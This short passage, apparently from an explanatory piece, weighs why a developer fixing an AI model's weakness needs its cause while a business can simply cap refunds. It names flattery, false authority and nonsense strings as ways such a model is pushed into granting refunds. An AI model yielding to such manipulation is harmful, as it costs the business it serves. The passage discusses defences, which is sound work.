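A developer who wants to remove the weakness through training would benefit from knowing its cause, because the wrong explanation could lead to the wrong training examples. A company that only needs to limit its losses doesn't need to know the cause, since a cap on refunds works equally well against flattery, false authority and nonsense strings.
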